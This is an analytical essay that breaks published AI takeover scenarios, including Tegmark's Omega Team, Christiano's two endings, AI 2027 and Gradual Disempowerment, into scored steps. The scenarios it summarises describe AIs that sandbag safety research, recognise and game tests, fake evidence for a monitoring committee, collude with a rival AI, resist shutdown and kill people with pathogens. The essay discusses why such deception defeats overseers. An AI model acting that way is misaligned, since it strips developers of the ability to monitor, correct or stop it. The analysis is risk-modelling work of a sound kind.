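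Films are harder because audiences, like the people who eat Collins's bread, judge by an unwritten standard. Reviewers write down part of it, and after watching a few hundred films Prometheus can predict their reviews fairly well. It can then learn from its own audience. The Omegas open their website with three series of three episodes each and add more every day, so each episode tests what people will watch, and a series that nobody watches wastes only some computing time. The step scores 2 because people in the film trade have practice at meeting the unwritten standard, even though Tegmark's Prometheus barely needs them. The Omegas hire screenwriters to make the company look normal.

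In the research step, the Omegas hire leading scientists at several sites instead of giving Prometheus robotic factories, which they fear it would use to escape. They hand the scientists reports by Prometheus and pretend that colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Tegmark says that ordinary research takes years largely because of slow trial and error, and that Prometheus avoids this by having worked out the next steps already. He gives no argument for this. A hired physicist has steady hands and can report what went wrong, but she has no practice with an effect nobody has seen before, so the step scores 3. Still, the Omegas take two years to produce much better hardware, which leaves far more time for failed tests than the week in Yudkowsky's scenario.

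Relying on human partners also limits Prometheus, because the people who lend it their knowledge decide what it may do with that knowledge. The Omegas first planned to sell computer games, which would have earned billions, but dropped the plan after a security specialist on the team warned that Prometheus could escape through the code.

By the political stage, Prometheus is mostly advising the Omegas, rather than the other way around. It tells them which politicians to flatter, whom to bribe and which candidates to groom. It gets local facts by watching the internet in real time, and the news channels pay anyone who brings them a story. The Omegas hold power at the end, so the story isn't strictly an AI takeover. But they rely on Prometheus to tell them whom they can trust, and would have great difficulty noticing if it misled them.

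The opponents in this story are oddly weak. Powerful people resist, and Tegmark attributes their failure to the speed of events and to campaigns that borrow slogans from both left and right. Those explanations are reasonable for an election. He gives only one sentence to the dictators who refuse to be bought, who are removed by coups and uprisings. A coup depends on which colonel will obey which order on a particular night, and Tegmark doesn't indicate how Prometheus finds that out.

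### Christiano's two endings

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes many AI systems that people have put to work throughout society, rather than a single AI or a group of conspirators. In Part I, society gradually loses the ability to steer itself. In Part II, some of the systems seek influence for its own sake, and people lose control suddenly.

| Step | Stage | Score | Where the knowledge comes from |
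|---|---|---|---|
| Part I: take on work with measurable results | Money, influence | 1 | Employers set the targets and hand over their data |
| Part I: find out what improves the measurements | Influence | 3 | Trials on customers, voters and citizens |
| Part I: outlast attempts at reform | Influence | 3 | The same trials, now with reformers in the way |
| Part II: look trustworthy in training | Independence | 3 | Training shows what people reward |
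| Part II: gain influence by being useful | Money, influence | 2 | Owners and clients explain what they need |
| Part II: outwit those who look for such systems | Independence | 3 | Long contact with them |
| Part II: fail together in a crisis | Decisive action | 0 | They need none |
| Part II: keep control afterwards | Decisive action | 3 | The posts that they already hold |

Part I of Christiano's scenario opens with the example of a voter, Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which works. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes the first kind of task far easier and the second only slightly easier. As a result, in Christiano's scenario, the police increase reported security by hiding their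 failures and companies increase profits by manipulating customers, though people do get richer for a while.

Learning what sways Bob scores 3 because Bob reacts. But each failed message costs almost nothing, and the employer pays for it. The step can be repeated so easily that it hardly slows the scenario down, despite its high score. The system doesn't need to understand what it is doing. A program that keeps whatever reduces complaints will become good at placating the public, though it may be unable to produce an explanation of how, and its owners may be unable to explain it either. Similarly, Polanyi's cyclist keeps his balance without being able to explain how.

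In Part II, Christiano argues that training could select for AI systems that want influence. Training tries out a vast number of possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence will score well too, because good results get it deployed. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. They would begin by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. He calls efforts to weed them out "immune systems", which he says work only while the defenders have some advantage in knowledge. Once the AI is cleverer than people, the defenders have to automate their checks, and the automated checkers may want influence too.

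The crisis might be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems fail, which puts other systems in situations unlike any in their training, and those fail as well. This step scores 0 for an unusual reason. A lack of situated knowledge, which holds an AI back in most of these scenarios, can help cause the failures here. A system that knew how to run a port during a war, for example, would keep running it.

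Keeping control after a takeover is different, because people would be trying hard to regain it and nobody would have rehearsed this step. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems already run much of the police, the bureaucracy and the army. In a quieter version, a commander gives an order and nothing happens.

In a comment on Christiano's LessWrong post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers would think no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that "influence" was a misleading word, since he counted control of the military as a central example. He added that the failure would come soon after it became possible, well before machines could beat a united humanity in open war. A system that already runs an army needs less adversary-specific knowledge, because it doesn't have to learn how to defeat that army.

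Shulman also doubted that the situation in Part I could last. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to repair the damage, and if they weren't, people would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano's median outcome was better than either of his endings, with people solving the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the eight scenarios and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains a series of models, Agent-0 to Agent-5, each of which helps to build the next. The scenario has two endings, and the AI wins in the "race" ending.

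| Step | Stage | Score | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate OpenBrain's research | Compute | 2, new science | Its researchers, and paid workers who record themselves |
| Appear to share the company's values | Independence | 3 | Training and repeated tests |
| Build a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 | Independence | 0, new science | Agent-4 studies its own workings |
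| Fake the evidence that Agent-5 is safe | Independence | 3 | It reads the company's messages and designed most of the monitoring |
| Become a trusted adviser in government | Influence | 2 | Officials talk to it for hours every day |
| Take charge of OpenBrain's compute and much of the economy | Money, compute | 1 | The company and its customers hand these over |
| Enter the armed forces | Influence | 2 | Officers and military data |
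| Build robot factories | Physical infrastructure | 3, new science | Workers carry out its instructions |
| Make a sham treaty with the Chinese AI | Influence | 3 | Each AI can judge the other by itself |
| Kill almost everyone with engineered pathogens | Decisive action | 3, new science | Its own research |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain spends heavily to turn tacit knowledge into data. In January 2027 it is paying billions of dollars to people who record themselves doing long tasks. Its models are still slow to acquire "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running, because results take a long time and there is little data to learn from. In June, research would still slow by half without the human staff. Passing on this knowledge takes months even in AI research, the one field where the AI is surrounded by experts who want it to improve.

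Agent-4 also misjudges its opponent. It has learned to recognise tests, which are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and it behaves well in them. Then Agent-3, which is supposed to watch it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research. This suggests that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Other warning signs support this, and someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

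Agent-4 makes the same mistake in both endings of AI 2027, and a difference of two votes on a committee of company and government representatives decides whether its plan survives. In one ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, mainly because DeepCent is two months behind, although the warning-shot argument implies that the mistake should end the plan. In the other, it votes six to four to slow down. The staff then cut the link that Agent-4's copies use to share memories, the copies contradict one another under questioning, and OpenBrain shuts the model down.

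After the vote, Agent-5's job is much easier. It reads the company's emails and Slack messages and works out what evidence would alarm or reassure the committee. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, it builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts that gives the right answer in every test case but wrongly declares Agent-5's own thoughts harmless. The step scores 3, but the committee wants to believe the result.

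*AI 2027* says its story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist, so winning over officials scores 2. Agent-5 gains more from what officials tell it. Ministers, generals and members of Congress talk to it for hours a day, and within a few months it knows everything of consequence in the company and the government. If two officials stopped speaking, for example, Agent-5 would hear about it when one of them asked for help with the other.

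The factories are a harder case. America and China set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and displaced workers come for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, "instructing humans in every detail of factory construction". By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Knowledge goes from the AI to the workers. Some presumably also comes back, since the workers' cameras could show Agent-5 a bad weld, but the story includes nothing about what Agent-5 learns on the factory floor. The workers have practice with today's machines, and Agent-5's designs are generations ahead, so the step scores 3.

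Kokotajlo and colleagues come closest to addressing this difficulty in a footnote. In mid-2028 Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. They think it makes up for this by having read every book, reasoning at the level of a genius and learning faster than any person, so some people remain better at niche skills only for a short period. They may be right, but the factory step depends mostly on this claim, and the comparisons offered in support of fast growth don't test it. One is the conversion of civilian factories to war production in the Second World War, when engineers already knew how to build aeroplanes. Another is that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, but those cars can't go on to build more factories.

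Trade helps more than the instructions do. A young robot economy depends on shipments from the human one, and a factory that buys a ball bearing benefits from the bearing maker's experience without having to acquire it. The factory has this benefit only as long as someone continues to make the bearings.

In the sham treaty, DeepCent's AI gets its adversary-specific knowledge from an unusual source, its own similarity to Agent-5. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two may be similar because DeepCent had earlier worked with a stolen copy of Agent-2. Together they design a replacement, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve their people but which actually serves the two AIs.

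In 2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen pathogens that spread quietly, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. It can't have rehearsed this on whole cities, so the step scores 3. But a failure would do it little harm, because it already has the robots, the drones and the trust of governments. In December 2027, Agent-5 might have managed a coup, but it preferred to wait, because people could probably still have shut it down and they had nuclear weapons. By waiting, the AIs turn a step they would have had only one chance at into one they could survive getting wrong, and people's growing trust makes the wait safe.

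### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the last scenario, which involves no plot or attack. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human work to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and wages have long accounted for about 60 per cent of its output. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and have less to spend, and firms and governments have less reason to care what they want.

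| Step | Stage | Score | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over people's jobs | Money | 2 | Employers and the workers they replace |
| Decide on hiring, investment and suppliers | Money, compute | 1 | The firms' own records |
| Replace people as artists and companions | Influence | 2 | Users, who show what they like |
| Let states live on taxes from AI profits | Influence | 0 | It needs none |
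| Wear down attempts to protect human work | Influence | 2 | Companies that already know how to lobby |
| Price people out of land and energy | Decisive action | 0 | The market does it |

This scenario has no stage of independence, because no AI in it tries to escape. Firms hand decisions to AI because they fear competitors that already have, and because copying an AI worker is far cheaper than training a person. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes for people but few equivalents for AI. The AI doesn't have to find out how much automation the public will accept, because thousands of firms try different amounts and those that automate too much or too little lose business.

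In the milder form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or public payments but steer less and less of the economy. In the severe form, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. The last row of the table describes the severe form and scores 0 because the firms can act on prices alone, like the users of tin in Hayek's example, and a firm bidding for a farmer's land to build a data centre doesn't need to know anything about the farmer.

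*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reduces the scenario to a short chain in which widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to unmet basic needs. Because there is no single system to switch off, much of the remedy the paper proposes lies in how society integrates AI and provides for people. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

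Situated knowledge could interrupt this process. Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate how much human work lies behind an ordinary purchase, since it takes farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas. Their discussion of AI mostly concerns the thinking in such a chain, but a farmer also knows which corner of his field floods, and a buyer knows which supplier waters down his claims. As long as a firm can't get this knowledge any other way, it has to pay the people who have it, and they keep some influence. Tacit knowledge protects people here by keeping them employed, whereas in the other scenarios it protects them by making an attack difficult.

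That protection could fail without any advance in robotics. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work they think AI will soon do, and firms to stop offering that training. The skills would then disappear from the workforce as the people who had them retired, whether or not an AI had learned them first. If none had, the economy might depend on skills that neither people nor machines had.

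### The limits of borrowed knowledge

An AI with a job has a great advantage over one hiding on a stolen server, because its clients have to explain their problems to get help, its colleagues correct its mistakes, and its employer pays for the processors. In these four scenarios, no step towards money or compute scores above 2, and people volunteer what those steps require.

But people share their knowledge for particular purposes. The Omegas' scientists are glad to help with a better battery, but nobody at OpenBrain would explain to Agent-5 how to get a faulty safety case past the committee. An AI with something to hide can't ask the people it is hiding it from, so it has to work out for itself whom to trust, what will go unremarked and what will raise suspicion. For such an AI, using people's knowledge mostly replaces one need for situated knowledge with another.

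The Omegas' secret plan requires a lot of this judgement. They start with cartoons because realistic films would make people ask who the actors were. They place their fake production companies in Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, which few journalists will visit. When their bills for rented computers begin to look strange, they build their own data centres. Each time, they have to guess what would make outsiders curious, and they guess well because they have lived among such people all their lives.

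An employed AI gets plenty of practice at reading the people it works with. In AI 2027, Agent-3 gains trust by giving good advice on small decisions, and a poor suggestion about a budget does it little harm. Thousands of such exchanges could teach it a lot about what a particular executive likes to hear, but only while the executive suspects nothing. In the same scenario, Agent-4's overseers catch it even though it has daily contact with them.

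The scenarios that don't depend on secrecy avoid this problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment* and in Part I of Christiano's post, no AI system has to judge what people will tolerate, because firms across the economy find out by trial and error, and a firm that misjudges its customers fails without slowing the others. Borrowing people's knowledge removes most of the need for AI systems to have their own in these scenarios, but the scenarios do depend on people failing to act together. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind, which is a good reason for one country to hesitate to do so alone, but a weaker reason if the leading countries slow down at the same time.

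An AI that gets its knowledge from people also gets their mistakes and gaps. A police system that learns from reported crime misses the crime nobody reports. An adviser that reads a ministry's emails learns only what staff were willing to put in writing. It will pick up some of the rest in conversation, but staff won't mention what they assume everyone knows. These gaps do little harm while the AI is still advising people who could fill them, but they become dangerous to it when it has to act alone.

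People can also stop supplying knowledge. In AI 2027, they still can in December 2027, although many officials would feel as if they had lost a laptop and a best friend together if they lost Agent-5. The AIs don't kill people on a large scale until they have almost nothing left to learn from them. By then, human businesses trade with the robot economy only in a few niches, such as collecting old equipment to sell for scrap.

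## When the knowledge-heavy steps come

The eight scenarios have 68 steps in total, and 27 of them score 3. The table groups the scores by stage. Scores within a cell follow the order of the story, and a step that belongs to two stages appears under both. A dash means the scenario has no step at that stage. Christiano's two endings have separate rows because each is its own sequence.

| Scenario | Independence | Money | Compute | Influence | Physical infrastructure | Decisive action |
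|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's week | – | – | – | 2 | 0, 1, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Bostrom's four phases | 3, 3 | 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Clymer's U3 | 3, 1, 2 | – | 2, 2 | 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Sable | 0, 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tegmark's Omega Team | 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Christiano, Part I | – | 1 | – | 1, 3, 3 | – | – |
| Christiano, Part II | 3, 3 | 2 | – | 2 | – | 0, 3 |
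| AI 2027 | 3, 0, 3 | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradual Disempowerment | – | 2, 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 2 | – | 0 |

No step towards getting money or compute scores above 2. All six scenarios with a physical infrastructure stage have at least one step in it that scores 3. Every step in the decisive action stage scores either 0 or 3, depending mostly on whether anyone can still resist.

### The order of the scores

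Two measures show whether the demanding steps come late. One compares the mean score of the first half of the steps with that of the second half, leaving out the middle step if the number of steps is odd. The other is the position of the first step that scores 3.

In AI 2027, for example, the first five steps score 2, 3, 0, 3 and 2, an average of 2.0. The last five score 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, an average of 2.4. The first step to score 3 is the second of the ten.

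| Scenario | Scores in order | First half | Second half | First 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's week | 0 1 2 3 3 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4th of 6 |
| Bostrom's four phases | 2 0 3 3 2 3 3 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3rd of 7 |
| Clymer's U3 | 2 3 1 2 2 3 3 3 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2nd of 8 |
| Sable | 0 3 1 1 1 1 2 2 3 3 2 0 3 0 | 1.29 | 1.86 | 2nd of 14 |
| Tegmark's Omega Team | 0 1 2 2 2 3 2 3 3 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 6th of 9 |
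| Christiano, Part I | 1 3 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2nd of 3 |
| Christiano, Part II | 3 2 3 0 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1st of 5 |
| AI 2027 | 2 3 0 3 2 1 2 3 3 3 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2nd of 10 |
| Gradual Disempowerment | 2 1 2 0 2 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 | none |

If the knowledge-heavy steps come late, the second half of a scenario should have a higher mean score than the first, and the first half should contain no 3. Only two of the eight scenarios, Yudkowsky's week and Tegmark's Omega Team, meet both conditions. In four others (Bostrom, Clymer, Sable and AI 2027), the mean rises, but a 3 appears as early as the second or third step. The remaining two have no clear order. Scores rise in one of Christiano's endings and fall in the other. In Gradual Disempowerment, the economy, culture and the state all change at the same time, so the rows follow the order of the argument more than the order of events.

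In all four scenarios with an early 3, that step requires the AI to deceive or manipulate the company that built it. Without the independence column, all six scenarios with a clear order would fit the claim. Sable's first 3, for instance, would move from the second of fourteen steps to the sixth of eleven. The two scenarios that already fit are also the two in which the AI doesn't need to fool its developer, since nobody is watching the AI of 2008 and the Omegas do the hiding themselves.

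The claim seems roughly right about what an AI does after it escapes, but wrong about the escape itself. This exception counts against the fear that an AI's ignorance would show too late, because its opponent during the escape is the developer, who is best placed to switch it off.

None of these differences is large. In AI 2027, the two halves' total scores differ by two points, so scoring one early step a point higher and one late step a point lower would make them equal. Short scenarios can also fit the claim by chance. If Yudkowsky's six steps came in random order, both steps that scored 3 would fall in the second half one time in five.

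### Changing the rules

The next table applies other scoring rules to the six scenarios with a clear order. "Claim holds" means a scenario passes on both counts.

| Rule | Claim holds | Second half has the higher mean |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 2 | 6 |
| New science scores 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Steps that need new science left out | 2 | 3 |
| Practice borrowed from people scores 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Practice borrowed from people scores 3 | 0 | 6 |
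| Neighbouring steps in the same stage merged | 1 | 4 |
| Independence left out | 6 | 6 |

The way new science is scored affects the result most. Stories about AI tend to start with research inside a computer, which is scored 0 here. If new science counted as situated knowledge and scored 3, the Omegas would face a step scored 3 in their first weekend, and the order in AI 2027 would reverse, with the earlier steps averaging 2.8 and the later ones 2.4.

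If we leave out the steps that need new science, Yudkowsky's scenario keeps only the mail order, the helper and the ending, none of which is rated 3. Sable joins the scenarios that fit, because its only early step rated 3 involved a new way of manipulating its own training. But that step also required knowledge of Galvanic, so Sable probably doesn't belong there.

If the practice that people supply is not counted, the same steps still score 3, and the gap between the first and second halves widens in four of the six scenarios. If the AI has to learn each practice by itself, the early steps become much harder. Yudkowsky's AI would reach its first 3 when it needed someone to mix the vials, and Prometheus would reach its first when it had to please a film audience. The claim therefore depends on people's willingness to help early on, whether or not they know what they are helping with.

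Merging neighbouring steps from the same stage, and giving each merged step the highest score among its parts, leaves the pattern only in the Omega Team story. The two halves of Yudkowsky's week then score the same, as do the two halves of the Sable story. Splitting steps can change the results just as much. Bostrom's AI gathers money, hardware and helpers in a single step that scores 2. Splitting that step into three, scored like similar steps in the Sable story (1, 1 and 2), would shrink the gap between Bostrom's halves from 1.00 to 0.25.

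Authors merge and split steps for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on their book's website, that they deliberately made this part of the story slow and easy to follow. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the contents of chapter 9. That would have left little more than the last three steps, which score 0, 3 and 0. AI in Context dropped the pandemic's successive waves from its video to leave room for the book's arguments.

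The exact position of the first step rated 3 therefore means little. The stage it falls in is more informative, because merging or splitting steps changes the number of steps in each stage but not which stages are demanding.

### Other ways to take a scenario apart

In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios, including a fast one much like Bostrom's and both of Christiano's endings. They sorted the scenarios by how suddenly AI capabilities jump, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems pursue, but not by how much knowledge each one needs. They also considered when each takeover becomes irreversible, which matters here because a knowledge-heavy step protects people only if it comes before that point.

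Clarke and Martin put the point of no return in the fast scenario at the end of the intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's sequence this is right after the second step, so all four steps that score 3 would come when people could no longer stop the AI. This doesn't quite fit Bostrom's covert phase, because if the AI still has to hide, people can still stop it. In Part II of Christiano's post, Clarke and Martin place the point of no return in the crisis, after the AI systems have got through two steps that score 3.

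Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to work out how separate failures could combine into an accident at, say, a nuclear power plant. Their catastrophe requires six conditions:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
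4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it.

If any one of the six conditions is missing, the catastrophe doesn't happen, so the tree is useful for finding places where people could intervene. It can't test the late-knowledge claim, because it doesn't account for which condition is hardest for the AI or when the difficulty arises.

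The tree also has no branches for earning money, gaining political influence or building industry. Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that stops an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. Once containment has failed, the AI has that advantage by definition, so a single condition covers most of the stages in the first table. The AI's knowledge comes up mainly where it might escape, for instance by tricking its gatekeepers or pretending to malfunction.

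Barrett and Baum used only true and false values and left the numbers to later work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits scenarios into parameters, but it focuses on human attackers helped by AI. Evaluators now expect similar detail from developers. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that Meta could identify the individual steps of its threat scenarios more precisely, and suggests fault trees as one way to do so.

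TakeOverBench, a website that PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched in January 2026, describes four takeover scenarios and lists the dangerous capabilities that each requires. The AI takes over through weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, self-improvement, or collusion among AIs in powerful positions. The capabilities come from a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and existing benchmarks track progress on most of them. The self-improvement scenario lists only one capability, "AI development". The lists are unordered, so they don't show which capability the AI would need first.

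Most of these capabilities are general skills. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* defines political strategy as the modelling and planning an AI would need to gain influence among many actors, and measures it with ForecastBench, a forecasting test. A good forecaster may still not know which colonel will obey which order. The site's definition of long-horizon planning includes coping with new settings "without heavy reliance on trial and error", so it treats managing without knowledge that scores a 3 as a skill a model could have.

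Situational awareness, by contrast, includes local knowledge, such as which company trains the model, where the servers are, who gives feedback and who has administrative access. Some of this is knowledge of an opponent. TakeOverBench lists this capability for three of its four scenarios, which fits the finding that the situated knowledge needed early on is about the developer. It doesn't require the same knowledge about a bank, a ministry or a rival laboratory.

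Capability scores also don't show how close a takeover is. In the comments on the post *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (2026), Otto writes that a score of 100 per cent would not mean a takeover, because nobody knows what level of ability is enough. Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, adds that an AI evading detection would have to make up for being worse than people in adversarial settings. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, proposes a stricter test, under which a skill counts as dangerous only if it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. If the constraint is ignorance of an opponent, a better score on a general test might not weaken it at all.

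### What the stories leave out

Scenario authors include the steps they think are worth telling, and they skip or only briefly mention steps that would bore most readers, such as clearing a shipment of pumps through customs. Twelve of the 54 cells in the first table are empty, sometimes because the scenario doesn't need that stage. But Clymer's row has no step for money, even though somebody must presumably pay for U3's industrial bases.

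*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says a well-formed risk scenario should include the initial hazard, the conditions around it, the events in causal order (including human actions), the points where a barrier might hold or fail, and the final harm. The takeover stories meet this standard unevenly. AI 2027 includes barriers such as a committee vote and a model that monitors another model, while Yudkowsky's week has almost none. *Why do we need social singularity?* calls it an unrealistic simplification to leave out the society in which technology develops. That omission also lowers the scores, because an AI that meets no officials, neighbours or journalists doesn't need to predict how they will react.

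The missing steps may well be more demanding than those in the scenarios. Most people who write takeover scenarios know AI companies and software far better than they know chemical plants. Someone who has never run a plant lacks the tacit knowledge to describe what goes wrong there, so those problems are missing from the story. If the missing steps are more demanding, the late scores are too low, and the claim that knowledge-heavy steps come late is somewhat stronger than the table suggests. This is a guess, and an engineer would have to go through the physical steps to check it.

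The early 3s may also partly reflect storytelling. In the index of questions about the Sable story, Yudkowsky and Soares say they made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". A careless developer would have made the escape easier and the story duller. But deceiving the developer also scores 3 in four other rows, including Bostrom's, which isn't written for suspense, so storytelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

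The eight scenarios aren't a representative sample either. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review in progress by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, notes that the field has no consolidated overview of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a survey that Clarke and Martin cite, researchers assigned about half of the probability of such a catastrophe to three scenarios: a Bostrom-like superintelligence and Christiano's two endings. They assigned the rest to war, misuse and other possibilities, most of which the table doesn't cover.

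### Whether the details matter

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject step-counting altogether. In *Resources for Part II* they write that a particular path becomes very unlikely after a few choices, however plausible each one seems. Even if each of fourteen steps had a 90 per cent chance of happening as described, all fourteen would happen only 23 per cent of the time. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they call their scenario "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since the real future would be full of details too odd for fiction. They still stand by the ending because they think nearly every path leads to it.

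*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses their analogy of the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a note from MIRI, the research institute where both men work, calls predicting the details "a relatively doomed venture". According to the note, scenarios can show that a type of takeover is possible and set a rough lower limit on what a superintelligence could do.

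This is a good answer to a critic who finds one implausible step and considers the matter settled. It also means the scores can't be read as a timetable, because a real AI might never tamper with a chatbot or order proteins by post.

However, the chess comparison supports less than Yudkowsky and Soares need it to. Both players can see the whole board, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant in a footnote to their answer that the rules are fully known, so the stronger player is just better at working out what follows from them. An AI planning a takeover would have to find out where many of the pieces were. Even when the whole board is visible, a strong chess engine can misjudge a position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates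 it as winning for White.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and not about earlier systems. They mean the book's theory of what AIs will want, but the objection also applies to its account of how AIs would take over. If an author doesn't commit to any particular step, evidence that a step is hard can't count against the story.

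MIRI does predict some features of the route, though. In its note, MIRI expects a superintelligence to give its developers no cause for concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. MIRI also expects it to manipulate or pay people if it needs human help in the physical world, and thinks it may run physical experiments as well as simulations. In the table, these features correspond to the 3s under independence, the 2s under influence and the 3s under physical infrastructure. The note is therefore a reason to discard the numbering of steps within stages, but not the pattern across stages.

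MIRI also expects a superintelligence to prefer strategies that nobody has foreseen, because they are harder to defend against. Such a strategy might well work without a laboratory or factory. It is less likely to work without knowledge of the developer, because an AI that wants to keep its plan secret has to know what its developer can see.

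## Arguments over whether reasoning can replace experience

A score of 3 means that an AI has to learn through its own trials. Yudkowsky and Bostrom think that a sufficiently intelligent system would need few trials, because it could work out in advance much of what people have to learn by trial and error. If they are right, some of the 27 steps that score 3 should score lower. Their critics reply that most useful knowledge comes from experience of the world, however intelligent the learner is. The two sides have argued mainly about laboratories and factories, but their arguments also apply, to varying degrees, to the other stages.

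### Knowledge that firms and armies keep

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the critics' case in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in 2023. Lee argues that knowledge is less fungible than computing power. A processor can work on one problem as easily as another, but knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Rocket companies know about rockets, chip companies about chips, and armies and their suppliers about weapons. Lee doubts that armies would share their knowledge with a rogue AI. He expects many AIs with different strengths, most of them tied to organisations that already have the relevant knowledge.

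He doesn't think more reading would change this. A student who reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks wouldn't become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 would mostly repeat what she knew. For the same reason, he suspects AI systems will level off near human performance on many tasks. This is the weakest part of his argument, because in mathematics or the board game Go, a computer can check its own answers, so a system can keep learning after it has run out of books.

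Lee's argument is stronger for problems whose answers can be checked only by trying them in the world. Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. Company founders can think of many products, but they learn what customers want only by trying to sell them something. A commenter on the essay objected that AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft, beats almost everyone although the game hides much of what the opponent is doing. So hidden information alone doesn't defeat an AI. But AlphaStar could practise on the game itself, and a StarCraft match is easy to restart. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that also argues against sudden takeovers, makes the same point about Go, where the AI could generate virtually unlimited data by playing against itself.

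Lee's argument about fungibility does little to raise the scores of the early steps. Even if knowledge isn't fungible, an AI with money can buy a rocket launch without learning how to build a rocket. He is right that an army wouldn't help an AI it knew to be rogue, but in *AI 2027* the armed forces let the AI in because they trust it.

Lee also says that people won't want to help unless they understand what they are doing and why, which seems too strong. A machinist can cut a part from a drawing without knowing what machine it is for. But if the part comes out slightly wrong, he can't tell whether the flaw matters, and he may not think to mention it. An AI that hides its purpose from its helpers therefore misses some of what they know. It misses the most when the work is new and things often go wrong, which in the scenarios is usually the physical infrastructure stage.

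### Designs that need little testing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that secretly spreads tiny machines around the world. At a set time they build factories for nerve gas or mosquito-like robots on every square metre of the globe. Lee isn't sure that such machines are physically possible. If they are, he expects that developing them would take years of trial and error, and equipment as complex and expensive as that used to make today's most advanced chips.

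He put this to Bostrom in an interview in October 2023. Bostrom accepted that testing was a difficulty, but he thought a cleverer designer could avoid much of it. If one molecular structure works only with exact measurements of certain quantities, the designer can look for another that tolerates some error. He compared this to Lego, where nobody has to measure anything after placing a brick.

An engineer who doesn't know exactly how much weight a beam will carry can make it thicker than the calculation requires, using extra steel in place of a measurement. But she has to know which quantities are uncertain and roughly by how much. A thicker beam doesn't help if the ground under the building moves. Lego bricks fit together because their manufacturer has learned to mould them very precisely. An AI that invented its own molecular bricks couldn't buy them from a manufacturer with that experience.

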